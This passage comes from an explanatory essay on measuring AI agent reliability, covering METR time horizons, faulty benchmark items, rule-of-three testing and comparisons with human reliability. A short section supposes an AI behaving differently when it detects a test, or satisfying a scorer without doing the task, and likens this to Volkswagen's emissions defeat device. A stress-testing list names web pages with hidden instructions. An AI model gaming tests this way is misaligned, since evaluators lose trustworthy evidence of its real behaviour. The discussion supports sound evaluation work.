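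Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online results page, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although all the new models were noticeably more accurate. The tracker has no results for the GPT-6 models.

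The agents coped well with broken tools and renamed data fields, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Rewording caused more trouble on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because a misread question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search. On τ-bench, the agent has fewer valid actions to choose from, so a misreading does less damage.

Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but often no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. The most accurate agent on the Princeton leaderboard succeeded 80 percent of the time, yet its discrimination score was 0.54, barely better than guessing. A company could not rely on that agent's confidence to decide which cases a person should check.

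Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models can approach a task in more ways. The most recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

### How much the reliability scores show

The overall score has risen slowly partly because robustness, which makes up a third of it, is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents on the leaderboard and has little room to improve. Overall scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80 percent. The least reliable agent falls about 2.4 times as far short of a perfect reliability score as the most reliable agent does, and it fails about 3.3 times as often. By this measure, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than it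 does in the raw scores.

The metrics are also more closely tied to accuracy than their designers intended. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. An agent that always succeeds has consistent outcomes and can easily be right about its confidence, but the same is true of an agent that always fails. This is why the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while one that succeeds four times as often scores 0.69. A consistency score is therefore not enough to choose an agent by without also knowing its accuracy.

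Five runs per task make agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of success on every task, its true consistency is 0, but chance agreement among five runs gives it an expected score of 0.2. The preprint's formula made agents look less consistent than they are, because it gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed. The range of 30 to 75 percent that Rabanser and colleagues announced was therefore in effect the share of tasks with unanimous results. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

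A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objected that the preprint gives equal weight to metrics whose importance varies by job. The reviewer also noted that two general benchmarks cannot represent fields such as medicine or law, that an agent's stated confidence may depend on how the question is worded, and that nobody had established how reliable the AI judge was. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested only one setup of tools and instructions on each benchmark, and another could give different results.

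They also consider whether a sufficiently capable model would make separate reliability measures unnecessary. They accept this for a model that never fails, but argue that current models are far from that point. Whether a company can predict a model's failures matters a great deal at 80 percent accuracy, but would matter much less at 99.99 percent, except for the most harmful failures.

For someone aiming for 99.9 percent reliability, the individual metrics are more useful than the overall score. A developer who sees a low score for reworded instructions, for example, knows what to fix. The overall score cannot be converted into a failure rate, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that the agent succeeds on 87 percent of demands.

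### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

METR measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It first pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, T₅₀ (the 50 percent time horizon) is the task length at which the agent has a 50 percent chance of success, and b determines how quickly success falls around that point. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 80 percent. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent can work. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

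METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original task suite, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, it estimated a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR could give only a lower bound for the 50 percent horizon because its suite has too few very long tasks.

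In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes the attention given to the 50 percent horizon, since half of all attempts at that length fail. He adds that a model whose 50 percent horizon is too long for the suite to measure can still improve a lot at 80 or 95 percent. The Mythos figures support this point, because tasks of around three hours are well within the suite's range.

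### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord's half-life model, from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses a simpler curve. Because the risk of failure per minute of human working time is constant, the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by T₅₀:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

The horizon for any success rate q is then

T_q = T₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

This gives an 80 percent horizon that is 0.322 times as long as the 50 percent horizon, and a 99 percent horizon that is 0.0145 times as long, or about one-seventieth. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, would shorten the horizon by a factor of about ten.

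The table adds measurements to compare with the prediction for 80 percent. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are Ord's. Those for GPT-5 come from METR's report, as copied in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The values on METR's newer suite come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
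|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, older | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5, older | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, newer | 4.9 h | 1 h 35 min | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, newer | 5.9 h | 1 h 54 min | 66 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

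Every measured 80 percent horizon is shorter than the model predicts. It is less than a third of the prediction for Opus 4.5 on the older suite and at most 60 percent for Mythos. The shortfall for Mythos is larger if its 50 percent horizon exceeds 16 hours.

No single row is conclusive, because the estimates are so uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At the lower end, the predicted 80 percent horizon would be about 102 minutes, which is within the measured range of 27 to 170 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". But noise alone would be unlikely to put every row on the same side of the prediction, even allowing for the overlap in tasks.

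Hamilton (2026) found the same pattern by fitting a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to change during a task:

P(success) = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long the agent typically lasts before failing. If the shape κ is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. Because of these estimates, Ord gave up the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With κ at 0.6, the 80 percent horizon would be 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon, which is closer to most of the measurements.

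For a given 50 percent horizon, a declining risk of failure means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, so it lowers the estimates that matter for high reliability. A declining risk also does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes more dependable as it works, because of the problem with pooled tasks that Zhao identified.

### Why nobody knows the 99 percent horizon

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. But the two curves diverge sharply for success rates well above 80 percent, as the calculations for Claude Opus 4.5 in the table show. Both curves pass through the model's measured 50 and 80 percent horizons, while the constant-rate curve is based only on the 50 percent horizon.

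| Curve | 99% horizon, older suite | 99% horizon, newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 4.2 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| METR's curve | 7 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Weibull | 2 seconds | 22 seconds |

The estimated 99 percent horizon varies more than a hundredfold depending on the curve and task suite. Ord compares curves fitted to all the results instead of two points and finds an even wider gap between the last two, a factor of 20. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve but concludes that the 99 percent horizon is deeply uncertain.

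Applying the Weibull curve to people shows that such extrapolation is worth little. METR's human testers succeeded about 50 percent of the time on tasks lasting an hour and a half, and Hamilton estimates their κ at 0.37. These figures absurdly imply that people reach 99 percent only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. A curve that fits tasks lasting hours doesn't explain people's mistakes on very short ones.

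METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more very short tasks, for which good human timings are hard to get, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as those at 50 and 80 percent, which have had similar trends. Even if METR is right, we can't tell from the pace how long the 99 percent horizon is now. If it were 20 seconds and doubled every four months, it would take about two and a half years to reach an hour.

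### Newer measurements and disputes

METR moved to its newer suite in January 2026, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and for Opus 4.5 by 11 percent, mostly within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on automatically scored tasks but did worse on tasks that needed judgment. Models also designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff did not consider any of them useful.

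The human timings are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The rate of growth changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but including people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, both of a model's horizons would change by the same factor, so the ratio between them could still be compared with Ord's.

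The tasks used could also affect that ratio. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. In that range, a small change in an agent's success rate can change its time horizon a lot. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 falls in that range, so its unusually low ratio may partly reflect the tasks rather than the model.

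METR's tasks are also more controlled than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score the tasks, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes are seldom punished. A system that is reliable on these tasks may be less reliable in a job where someone changes the instructions halfway through.

OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on its own researchers' work. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. At a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length should square the success rate, so 46 percent on the shorter tasks would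 imply about 21 percent on the longer ones. The measured 35 percent is another sign that the success rate falls more slowly with task length than Ord first assumed.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to run finished models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real work, especially at 80 percent success. However, the benchmark tasks and the real work are not equivalent. OpenAI also warns that its employees may give agents different tasks as the models improve, so the trend in the success rate does not measure the models alone.

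### Faulty test items

A benchmark can be wrong about whether an agent succeeded. Its answer key may contain a mistake, or its instructions may allow several answers when the scoring program accepts only one. If a share f of the tasks reject every correct answer, and the rest are scored properly, an agent with true reliability R gets a score of

(1 − f) × R

Suppose 2 percent of the tasks are faulty. A perfect agent scores 98 percent, one that is 99.9 percent reliable scores 97.9 percent, and one that is 99 percent reliable scores 97.0 percent. All three scores are below 99 percent, so none of them demonstrates even two nines of reliability. To correct for the faults, the tester has to know how many there are. If the tester knows only that between 1 and 3 percent of tasks are faulty, a score of 97.9 percent could mean a true reliability anywhere from 98.9 to 100 percent.

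τ-bench had a much larger share of faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit by Cuadron and others in 2025 that found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. If all 24 had rejected correct answers, a perfect agent would have scored 52 percent. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks for their main results, and accuracy rose significantly across the agents they compared.

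Removing the faulty tasks also made the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence appears overconfident if the answer key marks it wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because a task whose answer key always marks the right answer wrong gives perfectly consistent results. Running the benchmark more often would not have revealed the problem in the scores, but it could have helped auditors find the faulty tasks. If several strong models fail the same task on every run, the task should be checked for errors.

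Auditors who look only at failures will miss the faults that inflate agents' scores. When the Princeton researchers inspected their own GAIA setup, they found that an agent could read some answers in a file next to the task or find the whole answer set online, which raised scores without any improvement in skill. They also found that every task with a certain type of spreadsheet failed, however good the agent was, because a piece of software was missing. They have fixed both faults.

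To test for 99.9 percent reliability, a benchmark must score far fewer than one task in 1,000 incorrectly, or its mistakes will outnumber the agent's. Discarding suspect tasks helps but leaves fewer tasks. Five runs of the 26 remaining τ-bench tasks give 130 results, so one failure lowers the score by about 0.8 percentage points, nearly eight times the 0.1 percent failure rate that the target allows.

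## How much testing a near-perfect claim needs

Even a benchmark that grades every task correctly may have too few tasks to show that an agent is highly reliable. If all 130 of those τ-bench results had been successes, and the tests had been independent, the agent's true failure rate could still plausibly have been 2.3 percent. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about ten times as many tests to demonstrate.

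### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each demand, independently of the others. The probability that it completes n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

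p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians use the rule of three to set a 95 percent upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate of a system that has handled n demands without a failure. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is not an estimate of the rate, which after 3,000 clean demands could be 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million or zero.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a drug trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. The same question applies when tests of an AI system find no failures.

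The table shows how many failure-free demands each target requires. The last two columns convert that number into time, first for a service that handles 1,000 demands a day and then for a machine whose reliability is measured per hour.

| Target failure rate | Clean demands needed | At 1,000 a day | If each demand is one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days | 4 months |
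| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8 years | 340 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 820 years | 34,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years | 340,000 years |

For 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. For 50 percent confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, it becomes 0.7. At that level, a part whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass the test half the time.

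### Good systems that fail the test

A system that meets the target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands can easily fail a test that requires 2,995 demands without a failure, so failing the test doesn't show that a system misses the target. A system that fails once in 2,000 demands is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22 percent chance of passing. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance.

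A tester can make the test fairer by allowing some failures and running it for longer. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if one failure is allowed and 6.3 if two are, so demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 or 6,300 demands. The tester has to fix the length and the number of allowed failures in advance. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes the clean-run test only 5 percent of the time, but if its developer can start again after every failed test, it has a 40 percent chance of passing within ten attempts.

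### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 showed that no practical amount of testing could confirm the reliability that aviation requires of critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system that fails on average once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 1.14 million years of operation. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

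Programmers can also fix bugs as testing finds them. A reliability growth model uses the record of past failures and fixes to predict how reliable a program will be after the next fix. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the same calculation gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

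*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging improves reliability more and more slowly. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

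Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and a program then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 9 percent chance of surviving another 10,000. It would have to run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of surviving another billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built a system that reliable, they would not know it until after a great deal of use.

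The one-in-a-billion standard is still a reasonable goal, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years. Standards still don't fully resolve how to verify that a system meets it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level while recognizing that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

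### Faster tests and the problem of judging them

Testing is more practical when a system acts rarely and testers can simulate each input quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to their one-in-a-billion standard would take about 16 months. They warned that slow systems usually need more computing time per input, and that someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

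The main difficulty in testing AI systems is likely to be judging their answers. The hospital group's limit for potentially fatal doses was 1 in 100 million, which takes 300 million tests without an error to demonstrate. A thousand copies of the system, each taking a second per dose, could run those tests in three and a half days. If pharmacists spent 30 seconds checking each dose, they would need 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,500 people.

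A program could check the doses instead, but if it shared a mistake with the dosing system, the record would look perfect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate 20 years on. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judge of the results had become more important.

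### Miles on the road

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

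That is the best case, since cars as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over that distance. If self-driving cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they caused 5 percent fewer, it would require 215 billion miles. Differences in more frequent events take much less driving to detect. A 20 percent reduction in reported crashes would take 65 million miles to show, or three years, but fewer minor crashes don't necessarily mean fewer fatal ones.

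These figures treat the human death rate as exactly known. Kalra and Paddock point out that one year's deaths are only a sample, that many injuries and crashes go unreported, and that the rate changes (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994). A test that allowed for uncertainty about human drivers would need even more miles. Sampling error in the human death rate is small because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, but few other jobs have such a large record.

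### Sample sizes for a comparison

When nobody knows the human failure rate, the tester has to measure both sides. Let p₁ be the human failure rate and p₂ the system's. The number of demands that each side has to attempt is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.645 gives the test at most a 5 percent chance of declaring the system better when it is only as good as people. The 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is known as the test's power.

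| People fail | System fails | Demands on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 371,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 278,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 8,400 |

In the second row, people would fail about 37 times and the system about 19 times, so the comparison rests on fewer than 60 failures. Testing people may well take longer than testing the system. Someone who handles 50 cases a day would need 740 working days, or more than three years, to attempt 37,000.

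A buyer who doesn't need the system to be better than people can use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the system is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose people fail once in 1,000 demands and the margin is 0.5 extra failures per 1,000. If the system is exactly as reliable as people, the test needs about 49,000 demands each for the system and for people. If the system fails half as often, about 9,300 each are enough. Kalra and Paddock suggest this kind of test for situations where people would accept slightly worse performance but expect the system to do better.

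### When the test cases are unlike the real ones

All these formulas assume that the test demands are a random sample of the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on who is using it, and that nobody knows how to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another.

A random sample can also contain too few cases of a rare kind. If 1 percent of the hospital group's patients are small children, only about 30 of 3,000 random test doses will be for them. A test with no failures would support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the overall failure rate, but the rate for small children could still be almost 10 percent. If the testers had left children out, the test would provide no direct evidence about the failure rate for them.

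### When failures come in clusters

The rule of three also counts every demand as a separate piece of evidence. Running 100 tasks 30 times each gives 3,000 results, but only 100 different tasks. If the agent always fails on 1 percent of all possible tasks, there is a 37 percent chance that the 100 tasks include none of the failing ones, in which case repeating them won't reveal the problem.

Pan and colleagues found that disengagements were clustered in the Californian records of self-driving cars. If disengagements had occurred independently at a steadily changing rate, the month-to-month dispersion around the trend would have been about 1, but it was 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI. With a dispersion of 3, the data are roughly as informative as a third as many independent miles. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling by about 2 percent a month, but after allowing for clustering,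 Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change.

### When the system changes

Test results apply to the version tested. Suppose a service handles 1,000 demands a day and its developer releases a new version every 30 days. Each version completes at most 30,000 demands, so even a perfect record can't support a claim stronger than one failure in 10,000 demands. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to keep the same software for 12.5 years to complete the 275 million miles.

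Applying evidence from an old version to a new one requires confidence that the update did no harm. If there is a 1 percent chance that an update raises the failure rate to 1 in 100, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the expected rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do any amount of damage. They also cite evidence that in some large systems with a long history of fixes, another fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

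An agent that saves memories or searches a changing set of documents may behave differently between developer releases, even if its model stays the same. For systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues recommend treating every retained change as a new version, with independent testing and a comparison of failures before and after the change.

### When behavior differs under test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. Repeating the official test would not have exposed the deception, because the cars passed every time. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

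An AI system could behave differently when tested even if nobody designed it to. A model might recognize a test from artificial details, such as invented company names or an unusually tidy task, and follow rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use. It might also find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. In either case, three million clean tests would not show that the system is reliable in ordinary use.

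Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use by replaying real demands, and they can compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in monitored use. Neither method is enough for very rare failures, because testers can't compare the two rates without failures to count.

### Proving a narrow property

Testing can't establish very low failure rates, so engineers look for other evidence, such as a proof that a system can never do a particular harmful thing. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that such proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system with proof in mind.

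Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will always choose the right dose, partly because nobody can write a formula for the right dose for every patient. But a hospital could pass every dose through a small separate program that blocks anything above a fixed maximum, and prove that this program works. No dose above the maximum would then reach a patient, even if the model made a mistake.

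The proof would not cover a dose that is below the maximum but wrong for the patient. The proof also assumes that the maximum is right and that no dose can bypass the program. Like any proof, it could contain an error or rest on a description that doesn't match the real system. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

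A proof also supports the claim that a program has no faults, while testing supports a claim about how often it fails. If engineers are 99 percent sure that the blocking program has no faults, there is at least a 99 percent chance that its logic will not fail, however long the hospital uses it. A program that fails on average once in a million demands has a 37 percent chance of getting through the next million without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini say that proof supports a "probability of perfection", and they criticize standards that treat it as evidence of a low failure rate.

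A separate safeguard also reduces how reliable the main system has to be. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not let engineers assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed more protection had to add other mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini say readers often credit them with a similar universal limit, which they never proposed. They think the strongest claim engineers can support depends on the system and the evidence available, since safety software ranges from a few lines of code to an air traffic control network.

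### Stress testing

Engineers often learn more from a few harsh tests than from many ordinary ones. A beam that holds twice its intended load will also hold the intended load. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software rarely works this way, because it usually fails because of an unexpected combination of events rather than too much of one identifiable stress. An AI system that handles a badly garbled request might still fail on a clear one.

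Testers can still concentrate on situations known to be difficult. Suppose 1 in 1,000 doses is for a patient with kidney failure, and the dosing system gets 3,000 of these right in a row. Testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate for such patients is below 1 in 1,000, so these patients account for fewer than one failure per million doses overall. A random sample would need about 3 million doses to include 3,000 for patients with kidney failure.

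This calculation requires knowing how common the difficult cases are, and it leaves out difficulties that the testers didn't think of. Testers still need to test other patients' cases separately. Pan and colleagues list ways to stress an AI agent, including corrupted memory, broken tools and web pages with hidden instructions. They recommend using such tests to learn how performance degrades and whether the safeguards work, which doesn't require converting the results into a failure rate for normal use.

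### Prior evidence

Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine a test with what people already know. An observer starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two parameters, a and b. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

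If a is 1, b acts like the number of failure-free hours the observer has already seen. An observer with a b of one million initially gives the system an even chance of lasting a million hours. After a 1,000-hour test with no failures, that period rises to 1,001,000 hours. The test adds so little that the claim of a million hours still depends almost entirely on the reasons for the prior.

The developer's record is one possible reason to believe that a new product will meet its target. If all n earlier products met their targets and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of a miss is still 1 in 12. Even this assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. This is a serious problem for a new AI model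 trained on different data and connected to new tools.

A good record and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini expect the improvement to be modest. The method is still useful because the observer has to state the prior, so a buyer can ask the supplier why b should be one million rather than 1,000.

### Staged deployment

The remaining option is to start using the system before anyone knows it is near-perfect, and collect the evidence in use. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with regulations that authorities revise on a schedule as data accumulate. Pan and colleagues advise limiting early use to tasks where a person confirms the result, and blocking irreversible actions until field use has shown that the controls work.

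For example, the hospital group could have doctors approve the system's first 3,000 doses. If none is wrong, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and the group might let the system set the next 30,000 doses without approval, provided they are of things like vitamins, where a wrong dose would do no harm. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion gives a 91 percent chance of at least one failure among those 30,000. The group should therefore expand only into work where it can tolerate the failures that its evidence has not ruled out.

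Staged deployment also depends on staff noticing failures. If they detect only half of them, a clean record of 30,000 doses provides about as much evidence as a clean record of 15,000 thoroughly checked doses. Monitoring is slow to reveal changes in very low failure rates. At 1,000 doses a day, an update that raises the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 should produce a failure within hours. An update that raises it from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 will take about 100 days on average to produce one.

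## Judging whether a system matches or exceeds human reliability

A hospital group that monitors its dosing system will eventually learn how often the system fails. Even if its doctors fail equally often, that is not enough to show that the system is as reliable as they are, because the system and the doctors can fail different patients, with different consequences.

### Five meanings of "match"

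A system can match people in at least five senses, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. It fails no more often than people on average.
2. Its failures do no more harm in total, after weighting each one by its severity.
3. It is no worse than people in any important group of cases, such as children or night-time journeys.
4. It is no worse in the worst cases, meaning the rare situations where failure is most likely or most damaging.
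5. It is right on every instance that a person gets right.

Suppose radiologists and an AI system check the same 100,000 X-rays for broken bones. A missed break in the spine counts as 50 points of harm and any other error as 1 point. The results are invented.

| Meaning of "match" | What the testers count | Radiologists | System | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | All errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
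| Harm | Points of harm | 1,980 | 2,960 | No |
| Groups | Errors on 10,000 X-rays of children | 100 | 300 | No |
| Worst cases | Errors on 200 badly blurred X-rays | 40 | 120 | No |
| Every instance | Errors on X-rays the other side got right | 700 | 700 | No |

The radiologists miss 20 spinal breaks and the system misses 40, so the system does about 50 percent more harm, even though both make the same number of errors. The system misreads 3 percent of children's X-rays and about 0.8 percent of adults', while the radiologists misread 1 percent of each. The hospital might therefore use the system only for adults, if all the extra missed spinal breaks were in children.

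Testers have to name the important groups before they see the results. If they compare 20 groups, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance that a system as good as people will look worse in at least one. Testers could also make a system look better than it is by leaving out the group in which it does badly.

*Humans are very reliable agents* says self-driving cars have to meet the fourth standard, whereas benchmarks usually test the first. One of the essay's examples is racist abuse of customers at McDonald's, which serves about 70 million people a day. If one incident a year reaches the news and nine others don't, staff abuse about one customer in 2.5 billion. The number of incidents is a guess, but a language model with an excellent average score for politeness could easily be abusive far more often, and no ordinary test would reveal it. When the essay's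 author worked on an AI system for the company's drive-through lanes, people approved all of its spoken lines in advance.

A single exception is enough to fail the fifth standard, as it is with Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning. A system that met the standard would also meet the first, third and fourth, because it would make errors only on cases that people get wrong too. It could still fail the second by making a worse mistake than people do on the same case. But the fifth standard becomes stricter with every person added to the comparison. If ten radiologists each misread 1 percent of X-rays, independently of one another, at least one of them is right about practically every X-ray, so the system would have to be almost infallible. By the same standard, the radiologists in the table don't match the system either, because they got 700 X-rays wrong that it got right.

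### A checklist for a fair comparison

Any of these comparisons can give the wrong verdict if the test favors one side. A fair test meets the following conditions:

- Both sides face the same cases, or chance decides which side gets which case.
- Both have the information, time and tools that they would have in the job.
- The same definition of failure applies to both, and a failure is equally likely to come to light on either side.
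- Whoever marks the results doesn't know which side produced them.
- The testers fix the non-inferiority margin before they see any results.
- They report failures by kind, along with the number of demands.

Testing both sides under identical conditions may handicap one of them. A radiologist who normally reads the patient's notes will do worse in a test that shows only the image. If the system can't use the notes, withholding them from the radiologist makes the test equal but is little help in predicting which would do better in the hospital. To find that out, testers should let each side work as it would in practice and publish what each had to work with.

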